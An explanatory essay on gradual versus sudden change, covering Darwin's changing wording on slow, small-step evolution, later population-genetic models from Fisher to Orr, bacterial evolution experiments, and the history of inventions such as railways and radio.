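# Gradual and rapid change in evolution, society and technology

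## What Darwin claimed about slow and gradual change

Gradualism is the view that large changes happen gradually. Its best-known statement in biology is Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published in November 1859 and revised five times, the last in 1872. Darwin held that natural selection, the spread of heritable variants whose carriers leave more offspring, had produced living species from earlier ones in small steps over immense stretches of time. Biologists have argued ever since about how far he was right. Others have expected the same gradual change in languages, institutions and technology, and recently in artificial intelligence (AI).

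In much of the argument, people mean different things by "gradual". The word has at least four meanings: that a change happens in small steps, that it is slow, that it keeps an even pace, or that it stays close to its past trend. Darwin claimed that evolution is slow and happens in small steps, but he denied that its pace is even. He never had a measured trend to extend.

### Three conditions and no speed

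Natural selection requires that members of a species vary, that offspring inherit some of that variation, and that parents produce more offspring than can survive. Darwin gave the example of a plant that produces a thousand seeds a year, of which one on average comes to maturity. If an inherited difference makes a seed even slightly more likely to survive, plants with that difference will make up a larger share of each successive generation.

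Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in the number of surviving offspring, but these three conditions don't determine how fast it works. Suppose one individual in a thousand carries a variant, and parents pass it on unchanged. In each generation the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s, where s is the carriers' advantage in surviving offspring. For the variant to reach 999 in 1,000 individuals, the ratio has to rise about a millionfold. That takes roughly 1,390 generations with an advantage of 1 percent, or 20 if carriers leave twice as many surviving offspring as everyone else. An animal that breeds at 25 would need nearly 35,000 years at the 1 percent advantage, while a bacterium that divides every hour and has the twofold advantage would need less than a day.

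In 1859 Darwin wrote that any variation, "however slight and from whatever cause proceeding", tends to survive if it profits its owner. This allows for large useful variations as well as slight ones. But elsewhere in the first edition of the *Origin* he ruled out large ones, writing that natural selection can act "only by taking advantage of slight successive variations; she can never take a leap". The wording comes from Darwin Online, an archive that sets the book's six editions side by side. In the same passage he appealed to an old maxim of naturalists, *natura non facit saltum*, "nature makes no leap". In the closing summary of that edition, he added that every fresh addition to knowledge tended to make the maxim "more strictly correct".

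Darwin wrote that his theory "would absolutely break down" if anyone could show that a complex organ could not have formed by "numerous, successive, slight modifications". Darwin Online shows no variants of this sentence.

The first edition was just as firm about speed, but Darwin presented slowness as a concession: "That natural selection will always act with extreme slowness, I fully admit." He expected readers to object that selection, under the limits he described, would never achieve anything, and he answered that it would, given time.

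### Where the expectation came from

Darwin drew on geology for the long periods of time that gradual change requires. Charles Lyell's *Principles of Geology* (1830–1833) explained valleys, cliffs and strata by causes people can still observe, such as rivers, waves and sediment. Gordon Chancellor, in his introduction to *Charles Lyell's Principles of Geology*, calls the book a major influence on Darwin during the voyage of the *Beagle*. In the *Origin*, Darwin wrote that geologists had almost stopped explaining a great valley by "a single diluvial wave" (one enormous flood), and he expected natural selection to change ideas about species in a similar way.

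Lyell's method is about which causes to admit, though, and some causes that people can watch today, such as earthquakes, are sudden. This doesn't seem to have troubled Darwin. In the third edition (1861) he added a parenthesis on the great faults in the Earth's crust, where one side stands thousands of feet above the other, saying that it made "no great difference whether the upheaval was sudden" or, as most geologists by then believed, very slow and "effected by many starts". Either way, the sea had afterwards taken ages to plane the surface flat, and he wanted a long enough timescale from the geologists.

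Darwin took his model of the small step from animal breeders. A pigeon fancier picks the birds whose tails are a little fuller, breeds from them, and repeats. Darwin argued in 1859 that if people could get great results by "adding up in any given direction mere individual differences", nature could do so far more easily because it had incomparably longer to work. The analogy supports small steps better than it supports slowness. Breeders had produced both fantail and pouter pigeons from the rock pigeon within human history, and Darwin thought these breeds had changed so much that nobody could have worked out their parentage from their structure alone. Breeders also did not always start with small differences. Darwin noted that a breeder "often begins his selection by some half-monstrous form".

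Darwin gave his reasons for thinking that evolution is slow in the chapter on natural selection. In the 1859 wording on Darwin Online, selection can change a species only where there is a place in the "polity of nature", roughly a niche in modern ecology, that some modified inhabitant could fill better. Such places open up when land or climate changes, which generally happens very slowly, and a barrier keeps out better adapted immigrants. They also open up when neighbouring species change, which also happens slowly. A favourable variation must then appear, and Darwin thought that variation "is apparently always a very slow process". Finally, free interbreeding slows the change further.

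Every item on that list is a limit outside selection itself. Darwin was in effect inferring that change is slow because opportunities for selection are rare. His reasoning therefore gives no reason to expect slow change where a new place opens suddenly and the useful variants already exist. He did not draw that conclusion in 1859. He wrote instead that we see nothing of these slow changes until ages have passed, which more or less assumed that the process could not be observed.

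The fossils did not look the way Darwin expected. If every species descends from others through slight modifications, then the number of intermediate forms that once lived must have been "inconceivably great". In the ninth chapter of the first edition, *On the Imperfection of the Geological Record*, Darwin asked why the rocks were not full of them and called their absence perhaps "the most obvious and gravest objection" to his theory.

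Darwin argued that intermediate forms were missing because the fossil record was incomplete. Soft bodies are not preserved, he wrote, and shells and bones decay on a sea bed where no sediment is settling. He thought thick beds rich in fossils form only while a shallow sea floor sinks about as fast as sediment fills it. Few animals live in much deeper water, and where the land is rising, waves grind the new beds away. He had seen this along many hundreds of miles of South American coast, which had risen several hundred feet and yet had hardly any recent deposits extensive enough to last. He also argued that new varieties tend to start out local and spread only after considerable change, so that in any one formation they would "appear as if suddenly created there". Borrowing an image from Lyell, Darwin compared the record to a history of the world of which only the last volume survives, and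 in that volume only a short chapter here and there, with a few lines on each page.

This argument works as a defence of gradual change, but it is much weaker as evidence for small steps. If most of the geological record is missing, small steps and leaps would both leave gaps, and nobody can tell from the gaps which one happened. Only an unusually complete run of rock beds could settle that.

### The Weald and the age of the Earth

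The same chapter contains a calculation that became notorious. The Weald is a district of south-east England between two chalk ridges, the North and South Downs. A dome of rock once joined the ridges, and Darwin supposed that the sea had cut it away. He took the distance between them as 22 miles and the average thickness of the missing rock as 1,100 feet. He assumed that the sea wears back a cliff 500 feet high at one inch per century.

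Twenty-two miles is 1,393,920 inches, so a cliff retreating one inch a century would take 139,392,000 years to cross the Weald. The missing rock was 2.2 times as thick as the cliff was high, and multiplying by 2.2 gives 306,662,400 years, the figure Darwin printed before rounding it to three hundred million.

The estimate depends on the assumed erosion rate of one inch per century, and Darwin admitted that he had no measurement of it. In the second edition (1860) he kept the calculation but added that two or three inches might be safer, which would reduce the time to 150 or 100 million years. He dropped the whole passage from the third edition (1861) onward.

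Two other figures in the first-edition chapter imply a much shorter time. The geologist Andrew Ramsay had given Darwin the maximum thickness of all the British strata, 72,584 feet, and Darwin cited an estimate that the Mississippi lays down 600 feet of sediment in 100,000 years. At that rate, the entire British column would have taken about 12 million years to form. Darwin did not do this calculation, and he could have answered it, because he thought that sediment in any one area usually gathered extremely slowly and that enormous blank intervals separated the formations. Still, a reader in 1859 could have got either 12 million or 300 million years from the same few pages, even though the smaller figure was supposed to cover far more of the Earth's history.

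In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated the Earth's age from its loss of heat. He assumed that the Earth began molten and had been cooling by conduction ever since. If so, the rate at which temperature rises with depth is inversely proportional to the square root of the time elapsed, and measuring that rate in mines today shows how long ago the cooling began. Thomson's best estimate was about 100 million years, within limits of 20 and 400 million, and in later decades he argued for the low end. Darwin had dropped the Weald estimate a year before Thomson's calculation, so the calculation was not the reason.

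Geologists now date the end of the Chalk to about 66 million years ago, so Darwin's figure for the Weald was more than four times too long. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, some 45 times Thomson's best figure. Thomson did not know about radioactive heat, and he left out the slow circulation of hot rock beneath the crust.

A young Earth threatened Darwin's claim that evolution was slow, but not his claim that it took small steps. If only 100 million years were available, selection must have taken those steps faster than he supposed. An old Earth doesn't establish that change was slow, because it also allows enough time for long periods with little or no change, separated by quick change.

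### Huxley's letter and Darwin's revisions

The zoologist Thomas Henry Huxley, who became the book's most combative defender, finished an early copy on 22 November 1859 and wrote to Darwin the next day. He said he was ready to go to the stake for chapter nine, on the imperfect geological record, but he had two objections. One was that Darwin had taken on "an unnecessary difficulty" by adopting *natura non facit saltum* ("nature does not make a leap") so unreservedly. "I believe she does make small jumps," Huxley wrote.

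Because Darwin held that evolution makes no leaps, every gap in the fossil record became an objection to his theory. Huxley accepted Darwin's explanation of the gaps but thought he had made the theory harder to defend than necessary, since selection could work on small jumps as well as on slight variations. Huxley was not proposing that new kinds of animal appear in a single step.

Huxley's other objection was that if external conditions matter as little as Darwin supposed, it is unclear why organisms vary at all. Darwin, in his reply of 25 November, was delighted with the letter and took up only this second matter. What, he asked, makes a tuft of feathers come on a cock's head? About jumps he wrote nothing. He was about to start correcting the second edition, however, and in that edition the maxim picked up a qualification. More followed over the years, as the comparison on Darwin Online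 shows:

| Subject | First edition, 1859 | Sixth edition, 1872 | Steps between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The maxim | "old canon" | "old, but somewhat exaggerated, canon" | "somewhat exaggerated" from 1860 |
| Leaps | "never take a leap" | "never take a great and sudden leap" | "sudden leap" from 1866 |
| Steps | "the shortest and slowest" | "short and sure, though slow" | "short and slow" in 1861 |
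| Slowness | "will always act with extreme slowness" | "generally act with extreme slowness" | "generally" from 1869 |

Huxley's letter may have prompted the 1860 change, but this is inferred from the timing. The new wording was clearly closer to Huxley's 1859 view, since a rule against *great and sudden* leaps allows modest ones. Darwin never fully adopted that view. He kept the statement that selection can produce "no great or sudden modification" through all six editions, and Fleeming Jenkin's 1867 argument that interbreeding would swamp a rare variation gave him a further reason to rely on slight and common ones.

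Darwin's views on the pace of evolution changed more, apparently without pressure from others. In 1859 he had already called the action of selection "intermittent" and written that species of different groups change at different rates. The lamp shell *Lingula*, for example, had hardly changed since the Silurian, one of the oldest periods then known to hold fossils. In the fourth edition (1866) he added that many species never change again once formed, and that the periods in which species did change, "though long as measured by years", were probably short compared with those in which they kept the same form.

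The reasons Darwin gave in 1866 are mostly the bottlenecks he described in 1859, now used to explain why species go for long periods without changing. He argued that organisms have no inherent tendency to change or to progress. They change when variation has gone on for long enough, and when the climate shifts, competitors alter their habits or structure, or new forms immigrate, and in most cases such events come only after long intervals. By 1872, in a passage reproduced by the TalkOrigins archive, he thought it "far more probable that each form remains for long periods unaltered", and then changes again. A century later, Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould built a stronger claim, punctuated equilibrium, on a similar pattern. Darwin's version is milder than it may sound to a modern reader, because his periods of change were still long in years and short only compared with the periods without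 change.

### Did the theory depend on slowness?

A modern version of Huxley's complaint is that Darwin put too high a prior on gradual change, meaning that he was too confident in it before looking at the evidence. On this view, he doubted the fossil record when it failed to show gradual change, but he should also have sketched the alternative, in which species stay the same for ages and then change fast, because natural selection is compatible with that too. The general lesson for inference is to keep a model's essential parts separate from reasonable additions to it.

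One explanation for Darwin's view is that selection works on averages, averages need large numbers, and Darwin thought that large numbers need an immense number of years. If he reasoned this way, he was mistaken, because the number of trials is the population size multiplied by the number of generations, and a population of ten million supplies ten million trials in a single generation. But the reasons Darwin published concern how often places open, how often useful variations arise and how much interbreeding dilutes them. These claims can be checked, and the factors they describe would make change slow in a large population too.

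The complaint is mostly fair about slowness. Darwin had almost no measurements of the factors he thought slowed evolution, far too few to justify saying that natural selection "always" acts very slowly. To his credit, he later removed "always", and in 1869 he also cut the sentence that called variation itself a very slow process.

Seven years after the first edition of *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin wrote that species go through long periods of stasis (little or no net change) and shorter periods of modification. He reached this view by considering what must happen before selection can act. The complaint that he thought evolution moved at an even pace is therefore mistaken.

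Darwin's argument depended on small steps more than either Huxley or the modern critic allows. Selection can spread a large variant. But if a working eye arrived in one generation, with lens, retina and nerve all in place, selection would only have to preserve it, and the fit between the parts, which most needs explaining, would be luck. With many small steps, selection sorts the variants at each one, and the fit builds up. This is why Darwin could write that his theory would fail if a single organ had no such path. Huxley's small jumps are compatible with the argument, since an organ that took fifty medium-sized steps is still the work of selection. The theory does require, at least as an account of complex organs, that no single step produces most of the result. That is a much weaker claim than "the shortest and slowest steps", and Darwin would have lost little by claiming only that much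 in 1859.

### Four claims and three series

The claim of small steps is that each change is small compared with the total difference it helps to build. A saltation, which is a large change made in one step such as one mutation or one generation, would be a counterexample. The claim of slowness is that little changes per unit of time. It needs a stated unit and a standard of comparison, because ten thousand years is long to a pigeon breeder and short to a geologist. The claim of even pace is that equal periods bring equal amounts of change. A species that stays the same for a while and then changes is a counterexample, however long the change takes. The claim of being on trend is that a change falls close to the line or curve that fits past progress. This claim is about a forecast, so it depends on which curve the forecaster chose.

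Three invented series help to distinguish these. Each number is the level of something, such as the length of a beak or the speed of a ship, at one of four equally spaced dates. The table shows what a forecaster who had seen only the first three values would have expected next, by repeating either the last difference or the last ratio.

| Series | Forecast from last difference | Forecast from last ratio | Actual fourth value |
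| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The series 1, 2, 3, 4 grows evenly, and a forecaster who extends a straight line predicts it correctly. The series 1, 1, 1, 4 ends in a jump that neither a linear nor an exponential forecaster predicts. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 grows unevenly, because the amount added doubles each time. A linear forecaster finds each new value surprisingly high, but an exponential forecaster expects it. The two can agree on every number and still disagree about whether progress has been gradual.

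Biologists often express an evolutionary rate as the net change in a trait divided by the time over which they measured it. The trait values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 1, 1, 4 give the same rate because both rise by 3 over three intervals, so the rate alone doesn't show whether change was steady or came in a burst after stasis.

The table does not show how slow the change was or how large the steps were. The dates might be a week or a million years apart. The rise from 1 to 4 at the end of the second series could be a single saltation, or it could be ten thousand slight modifications that all fell between two measurements. Darwin gave the second kind of explanation for the sudden appearance of new species in the fossil record. Deciding between the two possibilities requires evidence about the individual steps, from heredity and from the way organisms are built.

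## Small steps and leaps, in organisms and in inventions

Darwin didn't know how heredity works, so he couldn't say how large a step natural selection could use. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin showed that the size of the step mattered. In a review of Darwin's book, also titled *The Origin of Species*, he accepted that selection could lengthen a hare's legs, because every generation includes an enormous number of hares with slightly longer legs than average, and plenty of those will survive. But he doubted that selection could do anything with a "sport", a rare and striking variation such as a sixth finger.

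Jenkin imagined a species that produces a million young, of which ten thousand live to breed. An ordinary animal then has one chance in a hundred, and a sport (a sudden variant) with twice that chance still dies 49 times out of 50. If the sport lives and mates with an ordinary animal, Jenkin assumed, their young fall halfway between them, with half the sport's advantage. The grandchildren have a quarter, and the next generation an eighth. He allowed the sport 100 young, of which about one and a half would survive, followed by nearly two in the next generation and slightly more than two in the one after. If the series continues, the number of survivors levels off at about 2.4 in a population of ten thousand, and by then nobody could tell them from the rest.

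A critic noticed an error in Jenkin's arithmetic in 1871. If one in a hundred young survives, a pair needs 200 to replace itself, but Jenkin assumed that the sport and its mate had only 100. With 200, the number of descendants roughly doubles each generation while the advantage halves, so the sport's contribution spreads thinly through the population without disappearing. But one sport would still shift the average of ten thousand animals negligibly, and selection would need a steady supply of new ones.

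The deeper problem is the assumption that parents' traits blend in their children. In *The Nature of Inheritance*, the opening chapter of his 1930 book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, the statistician Ronald Fisher worked out how blending affects variation of every size. If a child's deviation from the species average is the mean of its parents' deviations, and parents pair up at random, the heritable variance (the average squared deviation) halves every generation. Less than a thousandth of the variance in a population could then be ten generations old. Selection would have to use each variation almost as soon as it appeared, and Fisher found that Darwin was already aware of this in an 1844 essay.

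Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, which he presented in 1865 and biologists ignored until 1900, showed that genes are not diluted in this way. A carrier's child may not inherit the gene, but any child who inherits it gets the whole gene. Fisher calculated that under this system, chance alone would take about 1.4 million generations to halve the variance in a population of a million. Jenkin had conceded that if a sport's descendants all kept its peculiarity undiminished, they would soon "supplant the old species entirely", but he thought such inheritance contrary to ordinary experience.

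Mendelian inheritance removed the main argument against large steps, and some of the first Mendelians concluded that species arise by leaps. Fisher (1959), in *Natural Selection from the Genetical Standpoint*, later regarded this as a confusion. Genes are discrete, but the differences between species need not be, since a single gene may change an animal's height by less than a millimetre. Mendel's laws allow steps of any size, so Fisher needed another argument to find out which sizes contribute to evolution by natural selection.

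### Fisher's geometric model

Fisher treated an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its n traits. The optimum, the best combination of traits for the present environment, is a distance z from the organism. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, generally changing every trait at once. The mutation helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

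Let u be the fraction of a random step's length that lies in the direction of the optimum, so that u is 1 for a step straight toward the optimum, 0 for a step sideways and −1 for a step directly away. If the step has length r and starts at distance z from the optimum, the squared distance after the step is z² − 2zru + r². This is smaller than z² only if u is greater than r/(2z), so a longer step has to be aimed more directly at the optimum to end closer to it.

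When an organism has many traits, such as 25, most mutations move it nearly at right angles to the direction of its optimum, and u roughly follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. The chance that a mutation helps is therefore about 1 − Φ(r√n / 2z), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019) review this result and later work on it in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*. The table applies the formula to an organism with 25 traits at distance 1 from its optimum.

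| Size of mutation (r) | Chance that it helps | Size × chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

A tiny mutation has a nearly even chance of helping. With 25 traits, a mutation as long as the whole distance to the optimum helps about six times in a thousand, and one more than twice that long can never help. More traits make large steps less likely to help, so with 100 traits, a mutation only half that distance has the same chance of six in a thousand. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) gives the rule of thumb that a step has an appreciable chance of helping only if it is smaller than about 1/√n of the distance to the optimum, where n is the number of traits. For 25 traits, that is a fifth of the distance. The geneticist H. Allen Orr explained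 the idea to the University of Rochester by comparing mutations to changes inside a television set. Small adjustments might do no harm and might even improve the picture, but rewiring everything probably won't.

Fisher concluded that adaptation consists of small mutations. The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out in 1983 that this doesn't follow. A helpful mutation begins in one individual, and chance usually eliminates it before it can spread. Mendel's work did not refute this part of Jenkin's argument. The probability that the mutation spreads is about twice its advantage, or 2 percent for an advantage of 1 percent. Small mutations are more often helpful, but they help less, so chance eliminates a larger share of the helpful ones.

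The last column of the table is a rough version of Kimura's correction. It assumes that a helpful mutation's advantage grows in proportion to its size, and that mutations of all sizes are equally common. Mutations of size 0.3 or so are then the most likely to help and then spread, roughly 14 times as likely as those of size 0.01. Very large mutations still contribute almost nothing. Kimura's finding that intermediate steps contribute most is close to what Huxley had told Darwin in 1859.

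### Large steps first

Kimura looked at one step, but adaptation usually takes several. Orr asked how the sizes of all the mutations that spread on the way to the optimum would be distributed. *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation* (Orr, 1999) describes simulations in which each population had 25 traits and started at distance 1 from the optimum. Mutations had an average size of 0.1, and small ones were more common than large ones. Over several hundred runs, Orr collected more than 12,000 mutations that had spread. Their sizes followed a nearly exponential curve, with a few large mutations and many small ones. The curve kept its shape when he counted after 75, 90 or 95 percent of the way to the optimum, and when he drew the mutations from a different distribution.

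Large steps tend to come early, because as the population nears the optimum, steps that would once have helped begin to overshoot it. A mutation of size 0.3 has a 23 percent chance of helping at distance 1 from the optimum, about 7 percent at distance 0.5, and just over 0.1 percent at distance 0.25.

*Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* describes an experiment in which researchers evolved bacterial populations from six founders whose protein-making machinery was impaired to different degrees. Populations from the three least fit founders gained 5, 10 and 12 mutations in that machinery, while those from the other three gained none. This supports the idea that organisms further from an optimum have more useful mutations available, though the experiment doesn't measure how large the steps were.

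Orr's result also depends on the optimum staying fixed. In *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014) let it move steadily, as it might under climate change. Intermediate-sized steps then dominated, and more complex organisms took larger steps, the opposite of what Fisher expected. In their model the average mutation also grows with the number of traits, which may account for some of the difference. In *Gradualism, Natural Selection, and the Randomness of Mutation*, Maxwell and Sober (2023) use philosophical analysis to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that Orr's version can support a form of gradualism if the optimum is fixed, but counts against that form if the optimum shifts substantially as the population evolves.

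Genetic studies partly support both sides. Insect species in at least three different orders evolved resistance to one family of insecticides through the same change of a single amino acid in the same gene. Maize hardly looks like a relative of its wild ancestor, teosinte, yet Orr cites work that traced the differences to as few as five regions of the genome. Sceptics replied that selection by farmers and pesticides is harsher than selection in nature. Orr answered with wild cases, including two species of monkeyflower, where a few genes of large effect explain much of the difference in their flowers and a larger number of genes of small effect probably explain the rest.

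But biologists find large effects more easily than small ones, and Orr acknowledged that mapping studies exaggerate effects when the samples are small. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues used a much larger sample, of 5.4 million people, and found about 12,000 common genetic variants associated with height. Maxwell and Sober caution that such studies can only measure variants that are already reasonably common, so they don't show how large the effects of new mutations are.

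On the whole, the theory and the genetic evidence both count against Darwin's "shortest and slowest steps" as a general rule. They also give little support to the idea of great leaps, since even a perfectly aimed step of 0.3 in the worked example leaves 70 percent of the distance to cover.

### Monsters, doubled chromosomes and captured cells

Richard Goldschmidt, a German geneticist who had moved to California, was the biologist best known for defending great leaps. In *The Material Basis of Evolution* (1940) he argued that small mutations only fit a species to local conditions, and that a new kind of animal begins with a "hopeful monster", a drastic mutant that happens to suit a new way of life. One of his examples was the Manx cat, whose tail vertebrae have fused. The mutation merely makes the cat a monster, but Goldschmidt thought that in a bird with a long bony tail, such as the early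 bird *Archaeopteryx*, it would have spread the tail feathers into a fan and improved flight.

Fisher calculated that the larger a mutation is, the less likely it is to be beneficial. This is a problem for Goldschmidt's "hopeful monsters", which would also have to find mates. Discover's *The genetics of adaptation, mutations of large effect?*, which summarizes a 1992 paper by Orr and Jerry Coyne, calls Goldschmidt's view untenable but Fisher's too extreme.

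Goldschmidt was right that the size of a genetic change is not in proportion to the size of its effect on the body, a point Jablonski (2017) stresses in *Approaches to Macroevolution*. A mutation in one gene can give a fruit fly a pair of legs where its antennae should be. The legs appear in a single generation, which is a saltation by any ordinary measure of form. But selection had already built the developmental programme for making legs over a very long time, and the mutation only switched it on in the head, where the legs give the fly no advantage.

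Some new plant species appear in one or two generations. When two species cross, the hybrid is often sterile, because its chromosomes have to pair up before it can make pollen or eggs, and chromosomes from different species pair badly. If the whole set doubles by accident, each chromosome has a matching partner and the plant becomes fertile. Crosses with either parent species now tend to produce sterile offspring, so the new plant is largely reproductively isolated from them. This happened near Southampton, in southern England, after an American cordgrass crossed with a native one. Botanists recorded the sterile hybrid in 1870, and by the early 1890s a fertile form with doubled chromosomes was growing there. Troy Wood and colleagues estimated in 2009 that about 15 percent of the species-forming events in flowering plants, and 31 percent in ferns, involved an increase in the number of chromosome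 sets.

New plant species therefore often arise by leaps, but these leaps matter less for explaining complex organs. The new cordgrass was vigorous and soon covered large areas of mudflat, but it was recognizably a cordgrass and had no organ that its parents lacked.

The origin of complex cells is harder to explain by small steps. Nearly all animal and plant cells contain mitochondria, which supply most of their usable energy. Lynn Margulis argued in 1967 that mitochondria and the chloroplasts of plants descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and biologists now accept this. Kwang Jeon observed a similar change in his laboratory. In 1966 he found that bacteria had infected his amoebae and were killing most of them, and within a few years the surviving amoebae could not live without the bacteria.

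A cell that takes in a bacterium acquires thousands of genes in one event, far more than any ordinary mutation could supply. But those genes had already undergone perhaps a billion years or more of selection in bacteria. Human mitochondria, which descend from such a bacterium, keep just 37 genes of their own, while the cell's nucleus now carries the genes for more than a thousand proteins that work inside them. The transfer of genes to the nucleus after the merger must have taken a great many steps. Biologists still disagree about how complex the host cell already was when it took in the bacterium, and therefore about how much of the later complexity came from the merger.

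Fisher's model treats each change as a random displacement, so it does not cover a doubled hybrid or a captured bacterium, which brings in working parts from elsewhere. Such events show that a large step can succeed if its parts already exist and work. This is consistent with Darwin's claim in the form his theory requires, that no single step may produce most of an organ's complexity.

### Steps in a flask

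Individual steps are easiest to see in bacteria, because an experimenter can freeze them at any stage and revive them later. In February 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. Every day a researcher moves 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold on a little glucose, which takes between six and seven generations.

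In *Punctuated Evolution Caused by Selection of Rare Beneficial Mutations* (1996), Santiago Elena, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski followed the average size of the cells in one population for 3,000 generations. Although the environment stayed constant, the average size repeatedly stayed flat for hundreds of generations and then rose abruptly. They attributed each rise to a rare beneficial mutation that swept through the population.

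A sweep looks like a jump even though selection acts steadily throughout. About five million cells go into each new flask. If one of them has an advantage of 10 percent per generation, its descendants need about 115 generations to reach 1 percent of the population, and until then they hardly affect the population's average. They need fewer than 100 more to go from 1 percent to 99 percent. The average then shows no visible change until the next beneficial mutation spreads, so it moves in steps.

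A much larger change came later. The solution in the flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. For about 31,000 generations, none of the 12 populations grew on it. Then some cells in one population began to, weakly at first, and by about generation 33,000 that population had become several times denser.

In *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli* (2008), Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted the population from samples frozen at many earlier points. Citrate-eaters evolved again only rarely, and only from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later. The researchers inferred that at least one earlier mutation had made the ability easier to evolve, though it did not by itself let the cells use citrate. In 2012 Blount and a larger team found the decisive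 mutation. The bacteria had accidentally copied a stretch of fewer than 3,000 DNA letters, and the copy put an existing gene, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. Further mutations then made the bacteria better at using citrate.

Some biologists think the long wait had more to do with conditions in the flasks than with how evolution works. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported obtaining citrate-eating *E. coli* in as few as 12 generations by selecting for them directly. Their objection weakens the idea that the ability is intrinsically rare, but it doesn't change the size of the step. A copying error that moved one gene allowed the bacteria to eat citrate that had been in the flasks from the first day. This was a threshold effect, because a cell either eats citrate in air or doesn't, and nobody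 could have predicted it from the population's density up to generation 31,000.

### Mail coaches and railways

Economists and historians have had much the same argument about inventions. The economist Alfred Marshall printed Darwin's old maxim, *natura non facit saltum*, on the title page of his *Principles of Economics* (1890). In the preface to the last edition, in 1920, he wrote that "economic evolution is gradual". He added that an inventor of genius may seem to have changed an economy almost instantly, but usually turns out to have brought a long-developing movement to its culmination.

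S. Colum Gilfillan, an American sociologist, reached the same view through the history of ships. In *The Sociology of Invention* (1935) he described an important invention as an endless accumulation of small details, with no definite beginning or end. George Basalla made the fullest case for continuity in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), arguing that every new artefact descends from an earlier one. He looked for predecessors even for inventions that textbooks describe as breakthroughs. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 had a forerunner in the hand-cranked rollers that Indian spinners had used for centuries. Barbed wire imitated the thorny hedges that American farmers planted to keep cattle in. One of the first electric motors, which Joseph Henry built in 1831, rocked up and down like the beam of a steam engine.

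Basalla's examples show that inventors start from what they know, but not that they take small steps. Henry's motor looked like a steam engine, but it ran on electromagnetism, which physicists had discovered only eleven years earlier. Fisher could define the size of an evolutionary step as a distance across a fixed set of traits. Inventions have no agreed list of traits, so historians can usually find a resemblance to support continuity or a difference to support a leap, whichever they prefer.

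The economist Joseph Schumpeter illustrated the case for leaps in *The Theory of Economic Development*: however many mail coaches you add, one after another, you will never get a railway. He was thinking of the economic theory of his day, which handled small adjustments well but was little help with changes that no series of small adjustments could produce.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr divided inventions into two classes in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). Microinventions are small improvements to existing techniques, and Mokyr credited them with most of the gains in productivity. Macroinventions are radical new ideas without clear precedent, such as the hot-air balloon of 1783. Mokyr compared them to Goldschmidt's hopeful monsters. He thought that without an occasional macroinvention, small improvements to any technique would eventually run into diminishing returns.

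Field (1994), in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855*, observes that technology's steady contribution to total economic growth hides trajectories that are often highly discontinuous in individual sectors, where a technique may stay much the same for decades or even centuries before a breakthrough replaces it. Dated catalogues can show this unevenness directly. In a sample of 29 measures of electronic components, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, found that 77.8 percent of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single observed year. An advance that fast could still consist of many small steps by many engineers.

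The railway came mostly from mining, and Schumpeter was right that it did not come from the mail coach. Mines had run wagons on rails since long before steam, and had used steam engines to pump water since the early eighteenth century, so the steps from mining equipment to the railway were much smaller than a step from the coach would have been. The railway was a leap to coach operators because the earlier steps had happened in another industry.

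### Wireless and the change of use

In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, the management scholar Daniel Levinthal (1998) argues that this kind of migration, the application of an existing technology to a new domain, is usually the critical event in rapid technological change. He calls it speciation, by analogy with the splitting of a biological lineage. The technology may change only slightly when it moves. But the new users want different things from it and may have far more money to spend, so it begins to develop quickly in a new direction. If it improves enough, it can spread to other domains and replace the technologies already there.

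Levinthal's example is wireless communication. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected radio waves in the late 1880s to test James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. His apparatus only had to make a visible spark on the far side of a room. In the mid-1890s Guglielmo Marconi took a similar spark transmitter, added a tall aerial, an earth connection and a telegraph key, and used a more sensitive detector that other physicists had developed. He sold the result to people who needed to reach ships, where no telegraph cable could go. These customers cared about range, which increased quickly. Marconi sent messages across the English Channel in 1899, and in December 1901 he claimed to have received a signal from across the Atlantic.

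Ship operators could make do with Morse code, but speech required a continuous wave instead of bursts of sparks, and engineers eventually got a good one from vacuum tubes. They thought of the radiotelephone as a way for two people to talk, and considered it a defect that strangers could listen in. In 1920 the electrical company Westinghouse began regular broadcasts from Pittsburgh, in effect treating these listeners as its customers. Its transmitter was not very different from those already in use. By the end of 1922 the United States had more than 500 broadcasting stations.

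In *The Emergence of Emerging Technologies*, Adner and Levinthal extend the argument to the internet and say that the discontinuity in a technological revolution is typically the shift to a new application, with no radical advance in the technology itself. Broadcasting fits this very well. Marconi's telegraph fits it less neatly, since the aerial and the earth connection made a large difference to range. Hertz's waves hardly fit it at all, because a technology has to exist before anyone can move it to a new application. Mokyr's concept of macroinventions remains a better description of how such a technology begins.

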